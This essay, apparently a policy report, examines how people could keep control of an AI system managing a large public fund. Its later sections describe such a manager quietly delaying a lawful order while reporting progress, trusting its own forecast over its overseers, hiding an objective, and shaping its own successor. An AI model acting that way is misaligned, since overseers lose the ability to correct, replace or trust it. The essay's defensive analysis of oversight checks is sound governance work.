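The two failures could also occur together, because a faction that captured the manager would benefit from its insulation. Rules that stop officials from changing the system protect its instructions no matter who wrote them. A party with a temporary majority could write a mandate that favored its allies and then protect it from every later parliament. It could do this on the day the fund opened and describe it as keeping politics out. A developer that altered the system, or a group that obtained enough of the digital keys, would gain the same protection.

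Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that whoever governs the first project to build AGI would by default decide what its AI systems are trained to value, and could change that later. In the example fund, a faction that held the same kind of power for a few months could determine how the fund votes for decades.

Poland has had a human version of this problem. Bianchi and colleagues describe how the Law and Justice party, after winning power in 2015, filled the country's Constitutional Tribunal with loyalists. Constitutional courts are meant to be hard for governments to change, to protect judges from political pressure. After the party lost the 2023 election, the same protection made its appointees hard to remove, and the tribunal obstructed the new government's efforts to depoliticize the media.

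In the break-even example, a captured fund that kept its insulation might stay captured for 100 years instead of 10. Even if insulation cut the chance of capture from 20 percent a decade to 4 percent, the expected harm would double, from 2 years to 4. Leaving aside the manager's own failures, insulation would reduce expected harm only if it cut the chance of capture below 2 percent. If those failures added another expected year of harm, the chance would have to be below 1 percent.

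The failures could also come in the other order. If the manager had made households poorer for twenty years and parliament had been too nervous to replace it, a candidate who promised to take the fund back would have a strong campaign issue, and might well be right. But an angry parliament could easily hand the new president the manager's powers without dividing them first. Sri Lanka's Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 by promising to limit its powers. Three years later he dismissed his prime minister and tried to replace him with the former president he had defeated.

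## Which human checks keep the manager from becoming sovereign

A parliament can't foresee every case, even if it writes a very detailed law for the fund to prevent both political capture and an entrenched manager. Suppose a war closes the stock exchange for a month just before a payout is due. The manager could sell foreign shares at a bad price, borrow the money or postpone the payment, and the law might mention none of these. Someone has to choose quickly, and it will be the manager if only the manager knows what the fund can sell and has access to its accounts.

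### Who decides when the rules run out

The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt built a theory of political power on cases like this. Philosophy Now's *Carl Schmitt 1888 1985* gives his 1922 definition, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception". By an exception he meant an emergency so abnormal that officials can't sensibly apply the ordinary law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he thought lawmakers could never know in advance what an emergency would require, and could at best name who decides. He thought even that was unnecessary, since whoever can in fact suspend the law and restore order is the sovereign, whether or not the constitution mentions them.

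Schmitt is a bad guide to how a country should be governed. He sided with the Nazis after 1933 and defended Hitler's killings of political opponents without trial. Before that, he had argued that the president, not a court, should be the guardian of Germany's constitution. Vinx argues in *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship* that such a guardian doesn't adequately protect individuals and minorities. Schmitt's theory of sovereignty also fits many Western democracies poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody in these countries could successfully suspend the whole legal order, yet they plainly have one.

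Schmitt's definition is still a useful test because it depends on what someone can actually do, not on their title. George Schwab's introduction to the English translation lists the questions Schmitt raised: who may decide that an exception exists, who decides what to do about it, and who decides when it is over. An AI manager could end up making all three decisions without breaking any law. Parliament would remain legally supreme, but in each crisis ministers would wait for the manager's proposal, accept it, and let the manager say when things were back to normal. A president who could make all three decisions alone would also meet the definition, and a good design would leave neither the manager nor the president able to do so.

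### Four questions

Any arrangement needs four human checks on the manager. People must be able to change its goal so that they can overrule it in an unforeseen case. If it doesn't comply, they must be able to replace it. Since that takes time, they also need a way to withhold something the manager can't work without, such as access to the shares. And when the manager and parliament disagree about what powers the law gives it, somebody else must be able to decide who is right.

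In each case the answer is yes only if people would accept the consequences. By this standard, the parliament that might lose 3 trillion dollars by dismissing a wasteful manager can't replace it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that an organization may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterward. People also need enough information to recognize a problem and enough time to respond. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) calls a human approver "symbolic" if that person lacks time, competence or authority.

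Seven checks could improve the answers. No author has compared them for a public fund run by an AI system, so the judgments below are inferences, partly from arguments about central banks, armies and AI companies.

### A mandate and an expiry date

A legislature that writes and amends the mandate stops the manager from choosing its own goal. It could lose this power in practice if it relied on the manager's forecasts. Before amending the mandate, legislators would want to know what the change would cost, and the manager would have the best data. If every forecast came from the manager and showed a loss, legislators would soon stop proposing amendments. The legislature would need its own economists, with access to the fund's records.

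A politician could abuse the power to amend if it took only one quick vote. Canada makes that harder by requiring two-thirds of the provinces to agree. According to the text published by Justice Canada, the requirement applies even to an amendment that doesn't mention it, so a hurried majority can't avoid it by leaving it out.

Scheduled replacement limits how long a bad manager can last. If the manager's authority expires every seven years, one that goes wrong at a random moment has three and a half years left on average, compared with the hundred years in the break-even example. But this assumes that parliament replaces a bad manager when its term expires. If parliament renewed a bad manager half the time, the failure would last 10.5 years on average. If it renewed nine times out of ten because members feared the handover, the average would be 66.5 years.

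Forethought observes that blocking or delaying a political action is often much easier than starting one. It is describing AI company executives who want to fend off regulators, but the same fact works against an entrenched manager whose term expires unless parliament renews it. Parliament would be willing to let the term lapse only if a rival could take over immediately, and a rival could practice by running a small part of the fund. Norges Bank Investment Management's *investment mandate government pension fund global* allows no single external manager to run more than 0.5 percent of Norway's fund. In the example fund, that would be 300 billion dollars, which is enough to show how a rival invests but far too little to show how it would handle 60 percent of the votes in a company.

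A president could abuse this power by bringing the expiry date forward or by choosing a rival whose developer owed the president favors. Fixed dates would prevent early expiry. Tucker's rule that no single politician may appoint a committee of allies would make favoritism harder if the same committee also chose the manager.

### Incomes and votes

Parliament could dismiss the manager without anyone missing a payment if it fixed the payout by a formula and had a separate office pay it from a reserve. The formula might give every citizen an equal share of 4 percent of the fund's average value over the past five years. If the fund lost a fifth of its value in one year, payouts would fall by only 4 percent. The office would hold six months of payouts, or 1.2 trillion dollars, in short-term bonds from several governments. If those bonds earned three percentage points less than shares, the reserve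 would cost each citizen about 106 dollars a year.

The reserve would eventually run out, though, and a manager that elected company boards would still influence the dividends that refill it. The manager could also influence the formula's result if it estimated the value of assets that don't trade on an exchange, such as power grids. Politicians would be tempted to tamper with the list of recipients, because a "fraud review" can remove people whom the formula includes. To guard against this, the office could keep paying everyone on the list until a court approved their removal.

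Giving the share votes to someone else removes most of the manager's power over companies. Randomly chosen panels would be more reliable than the vote by all citizens that Trammell and Ho imagine, because most small owners don't vote. With one panel of 150 people for each of 500 large companies, 75,000 citizens would serve each year, or about one in 4,500. Paying each of them 10,000 dollars for two weeks' work would cost 750 million dollars, a little over 2 dollars per citizen. Competing airlines would have different panels, and panel members also buy tickets, so they would have less reason than the manager to favor high fares.

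Panel members would know little about most candidates and would rely on briefings. If the manager wrote them, it might still choose the directors, so the panels would need briefings from several sources, including shareholders who oppose the current board. A politician could try to control the lottery or the briefings, or publish members' names to intimidate them, so the ballots would have to be secret.

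### Courts, bans and a limit on size

Someone must investigate disputes about the manager's powers, and someone must rule on them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes independent AI oversight bodies with the power to subpoena documents and testimony. Auditors of the fund would need access to the system's training as well as its decisions. In an experiment that Forethought cites, a team that could only question an AI model failed to discover an objective that researchers had hidden in it, while teams that could also read its training data succeeded. Forethought also recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model right after training. Auditors who regularly checked the fund's manager against its fingerprint would know if the developer had changed the model.

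Auditors would use their own AI tools, which would help little if the manager's developer supplied them. Judges would also need people who understood the fund well enough to explain both sides, and such people would become rare. A minister who appointed the auditors could use their subpoenas to search an opponent's company. Forethought wants AI companies to share information with legislators from all major parties. A similar rule for the fund would make a partisan investigation harder to hide.

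Parliament could also forbid the manager to lobby, own media companies, control security forces or choose its successor. Under Tucker's principles, as reprinted by Money and Banking, independent officials should restrain themselves and stay out of broader political issues. A manager without a sense of honor would need a rule requiring this. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) names three things people should keep control of as AI systems take over more decisions: irreversible decisions, critical resources and a system's expansion of itself. The ban on choosing a successor would limit self-expansion, because a manager that picks the next one extends its own hold on the fund.

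These bans would be easier to write than to maintain. Ministers would ask the manager for advice because it had the best forecasts, and its advice could influence them as much as lobbying would. Even if a committee chose the next system, the developer might train it on the old one's decisions. The fund could sell its newspapers and still affect them through their advertisers. A politician could call an embarrassing forecast "lobbying" and suppress it, or arrange for friends to buy the newspapers.

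The last check is a cap on how much of the economy the manager may own. *The Digital Gorilla* compares limits on AI power with American competition policy in the 1930s, when officials used antitrust law partly to keep private companies from gaining "quasi-sovereign control" over essential infrastructure. If the manager could hold only 20 percent of the votes, and parliament gave the rest of the example fund to separately run funds, a three-month interruption would cost a household of four about 2,350 dollars instead of 7,060. Overseers could also judge the manager against a benchmark it influenced less, although a small loss could still take 64 years to prove. The Volvo projection implied that about a sixth of the shares could give working control, so the cap might need to be much lower than 20 percent.

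A successful fund would keep reaching its cap. If its holdings grew two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, its share would rise from 20 to 25 percent in about 15 years. Parliament would have to order sales to enforce the cap, and voters who feared lower share prices might prefer a higher one. Forced sales also create opportunities for corruption. A minister who chose the buyers and sold them 200 billion dollars of shares at 10 percent below the market price would be giving them 20 billion dollars.

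| Check | What it lets people do | How dependence could empty it | How a politician could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature sets and amends the mandate | Change the goal | Only the manager can forecast what an amendment would cost | Rush through a mandate that favors allies |
| Scheduled replacement with a rival ready | Replace the manager | Parliament renews it every time out of fear | Bring the date forward or pick a friendly developer |
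| Payout fixed in law, paid by a separate office | Keep incomes flowing while they refuse or replace the manager | The reserve runs out, and the manager influences company dividends | Remove opponents from the list of recipients |
| Share votes held by citizens or random panels | Refuse the manager control of company boards | Panels follow the manager's briefings | Rig the lottery or intimidate members |
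| Courts and auditors with their own AI tools | Settle disputes and discover violations | Human expertise fades, or the tools share the manager's blind spots | Use investigations against opponents |
| Bans on lobbying, media, security forces and choosing a successor | Refuse the manager new kinds of power | Ministers ask for its advice, and its successor learns from its decisions | Suppress honest warnings or sell newspapers to friends |
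| Cap on ownership | Make every other power cheaper to use | Parliament keeps raising the cap | Sell shares cheaply to friends |

No single check gives people all four powers, and a determined politician could exploit any of the checks. It is easier to judge how they work together in particular cases.

### A defeated government cuts dividends

Suppose a government loses an election and has ten weeks left in office. It orders the fund to halve dividends in opposition regions, where 100 million people live, until officials there agree to rerun the election. A household of four in those regions loses about 1,180 dollars a month, and the total withheld is 29 billion dollars a month. The old parliament, where the government has a majority, sits until the new members take their seats.

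Insulation works well here, at least if the manager pays the dividends itself and ignores ministers. But if it was built to obey any act of parliament with a genuine signature, the old majority could pass a one-page act and the manager would make the cuts. Letting parliament change the mandate in a day is therefore dangerous as long as a defeated majority still sits in it. Sweden changes its constitution only after two votes of parliament with a general election in between. Under a similar rule for the fund, the old majority could hold only one of the votes, and the new parliament would presumably not hold the second.

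The rule would achieve nothing if the finance ministry made the payments, because ministers could bypass the manager and the mandate. A separate payment office would keep paying equal amounts from its reserve. The government might dismiss the head of the office, so several parties should have to agree on who is appointed, and only a court should be able to approve unequal payments. Forethought suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. The office's software could likewise send any order for unequal payments to the court and every party in parliament.

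If ministers forced the cuts through anyway and a court took three weeks to reverse them, a household of four would be short about 815 dollars, which the office could repay. If the government refused to obey the court, the dispute would no longer be about the fund, and the police, the army and the regional governments would decide it.

Scheduled replacement wouldn't help this defense, and could weaken it if the government were able to call an early contest and install a more obedient manager. The bans and the cap wouldn't stop the order either, though the cap would make it less frightening, because families in those regions would have income from other funds.

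### A manager that delays

Suppose that a new parliament, elected on a promise to do so, orders the fund to move a third of its shares into citizens' personal accounts over two years. That third is worth 20 trillion dollars, or about 58,800 dollars per citizen. The manager predicts that uncertainty about who will control the companies will lower share prices by 2 percent and cost citizens 1.2 trillion dollars. It asks for clarification, commissions studies and reports that preparations are going well, without refusing the order.

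The forecast may be honest and even right. In the off-switch game, a machine that trusts its own estimate more than its overseers' judgment has a reason not to wait for them. Outsiders can't easily tell a sound forecast from one biased by training. Some delay would also be reasonable, since moving 20 trillion dollars of shares in a week could cause chaos. But if the manager may postpone a lawful change whenever it expects serious harm, it decides which cases are exceptions, which makes it sovereign by Schmitt's test.

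Parliament could let the manager object to an order without letting it delay the order. The manager would have, say, 90 days to publish its forecast, and parliament's own economists and the rival managers would publish theirs. Unless parliament then changed its mind, the order would stand, with a timetable. This would fit Tucker's precept that overrides be explicit and public.

The timetable makes disobedience much easier to prove than waste. After three months, an eighth of the shares, worth 2.5 trillion dollars, should have moved. Auditors could check this from ownership records in an afternoon, and a court could rule on it without deciding whether the forecast was correct.

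A ruling would still have to be enforced. Large funds usually keep their shares with a custodian, which is a bank or other institution that holds the shares and carries out the manager's trades. The court could order the custodian to stop taking instructions from the manager and take them from the rival instead. This would work only if the custodian didn't answer to the manager. In the example fund, the manager elects the boards of all the large banks, so the custodian would have to be a public body or a bank in which the fund has no votes.

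Whether parliament would go through with replacing the manager depends on the other checks. If the manager paid the dividends, members would again be risking 7,060 dollars per household over a three-month handover. A separate payment office would remove most of that risk. If panels cast the share votes, investors would know who elected company boards whatever happened to the manager, so the handover might frighten them much less. If share prices then fell by 0.5 percent instead of 5, parliament would be risking 300 billion dollars instead of 3 trillion, and replacing a manager that wasted 300 billion a year would recover the loss in one year instead of ten. Both percentages are invented, but any smaller fall in share prices would make replacement less risky.

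| Arrangement | Defeated government cuts dividends | Manager delays a lawful change |
|---|---|---|
| Insulated manager that pays the dividends, with no other checks | Holds if the manager refuses the order | Fails |
| Mandate that a simple majority can change in a day | Fails | Fails, because nobody can enforce the change |
| Slow changes to the mandate, separate payout, courts | Holds | Fails, because nobody is ready to take over |
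| Rival manager, courts and auditors, with dividends paid by a ministry | Fails | Holds if the ministry keeps paying |
| Slow changes to the mandate, rival manager, separate payout, courts and auditors | Holds | Holds if parliament accepts some turmoil in share prices |
| The same, with share votes held by panels | Holds | Holds at a much lower cost |

The last arrangement leaves out the bans and the cap because they would not change the outcome of either case within a few months. They would matter over decades. Without a ban on choosing its successor, for example, the manager might train the rival meant to replace it, and parliament would be switching to a copy of the same manager.

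### Slow powers over goals, quick powers over investments

The arrangements that hold up in both cases give politicians strong but slow power over the fund's goals and almost no power over single investments. One reason is that it is hard to reward a friend through a general goal. A minister who can direct single investments can send a 600-million-dollar factory to a district the party needs to win. At 0.001 percent of the example fund, the factory would be too small to notice in the returns. To get the same factory through the mandate, the minister would have to write a rule that applied to every company, and other parties could read it before they voted.

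Power over goals also has a much larger effect on results. In *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025), Norway's Ministry of Finance attributes more than 99 percent of the historical fluctuations in its fund's return to the benchmark index that politicians set. So a parliament that controls only the goal can still control most of what matters to citizens. The figure would be lower for a fund that controls the companies it owns, which is another reason to give the fund's shareholder votes to someone other than the manager. The Norwegian government adds that the fund isn't a tool for other political aims, which politicians should pursue through the state budget. For example, a minister who wants a factory in a poor region can ask parliament for a subsidy and defend it in public.

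Norway has recently tried both the slow and the fast approach. In August 2025 its fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, whose bulldozers Israel's army used in Gaza. Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) reports that Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg feared the sale had set a "template" that could force the fund to sell up to $230 billion of technology shares. That fear led to the November suspension. Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the ethics council over the suspension, said in Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren't at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025) that the decision "had no root in reality" because those shares were never at risk. *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by the anti-nuclear-weapons group ICAN Norway, notes that the suspension did not go through a parliamentary committee as usual.

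Politicians changed the rules because of one forecast, which a well-placed expert thought was wrong. A committee hearing might have settled who was right. For the permanent rules, Norway is taking a slower route through the commission's report, a public consultation and a debate in parliament, which gives opponents time to respond. Even members of Stoltenberg's own Labour Party objected to the proposal on nuclear weapons makers before the government had committed itself to anything. Stoltenberg called it a paradox that a NATO member's fund couldn't invest in the companies behind NATO's nuclear deterrent, News in English reports.

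If Stoltenberg's forecast was correct, though, a year of hearings could have been very expensive. This is the best objection to slow powers. Delay also protects bad managers. If parliament took two years to correct a mandate that wasted 0.5 percent of the example fund annually, citizens would lose 600 billion dollars.

A power to pause could cover most emergencies. Parliament's leaders, including the opposition's, might jointly freeze a set of trades for 30 days, and a court could end the freeze early. Forethought suggests a similar check for military AI systems, in which orders would need approval from several high-ranking officials and a judge might be able to veto them. Politicians can't use a pause to build anything for a friend, but they can use it to hurt an enemy who is waiting for the fund's money, so the opposition should have to agree. A pause would also do less damage if panels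 held the share votes, because company elections could go ahead during the freeze.

A few decisions, such as merging two large companies, deserve human approval because they are hard to undo. Norway's mandate requires the central bank's executive board to approve any investment in unlisted real estate above 2.5 billion dollars. The same proportion of the example fund would be roughly 65 billion dollars. Norway's ministers have no part in those approvals, and a large public fund could give the job to trustees appointed by several parties.

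Any power to act quickly should also expire automatically. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Schmitt's history of dictatorship, a Roman dictator originally held formally delegated power for a limited time, to defend an existing constitution. Tucker's precepts for emergencies forbid suspending an agency's independence during a disaster without a formal legal measure that the legislature and the public can see. Norway's pause was formal and public, but it had no end date, and eleven months later the fund still couldn't exclude any company on ethical grounds.
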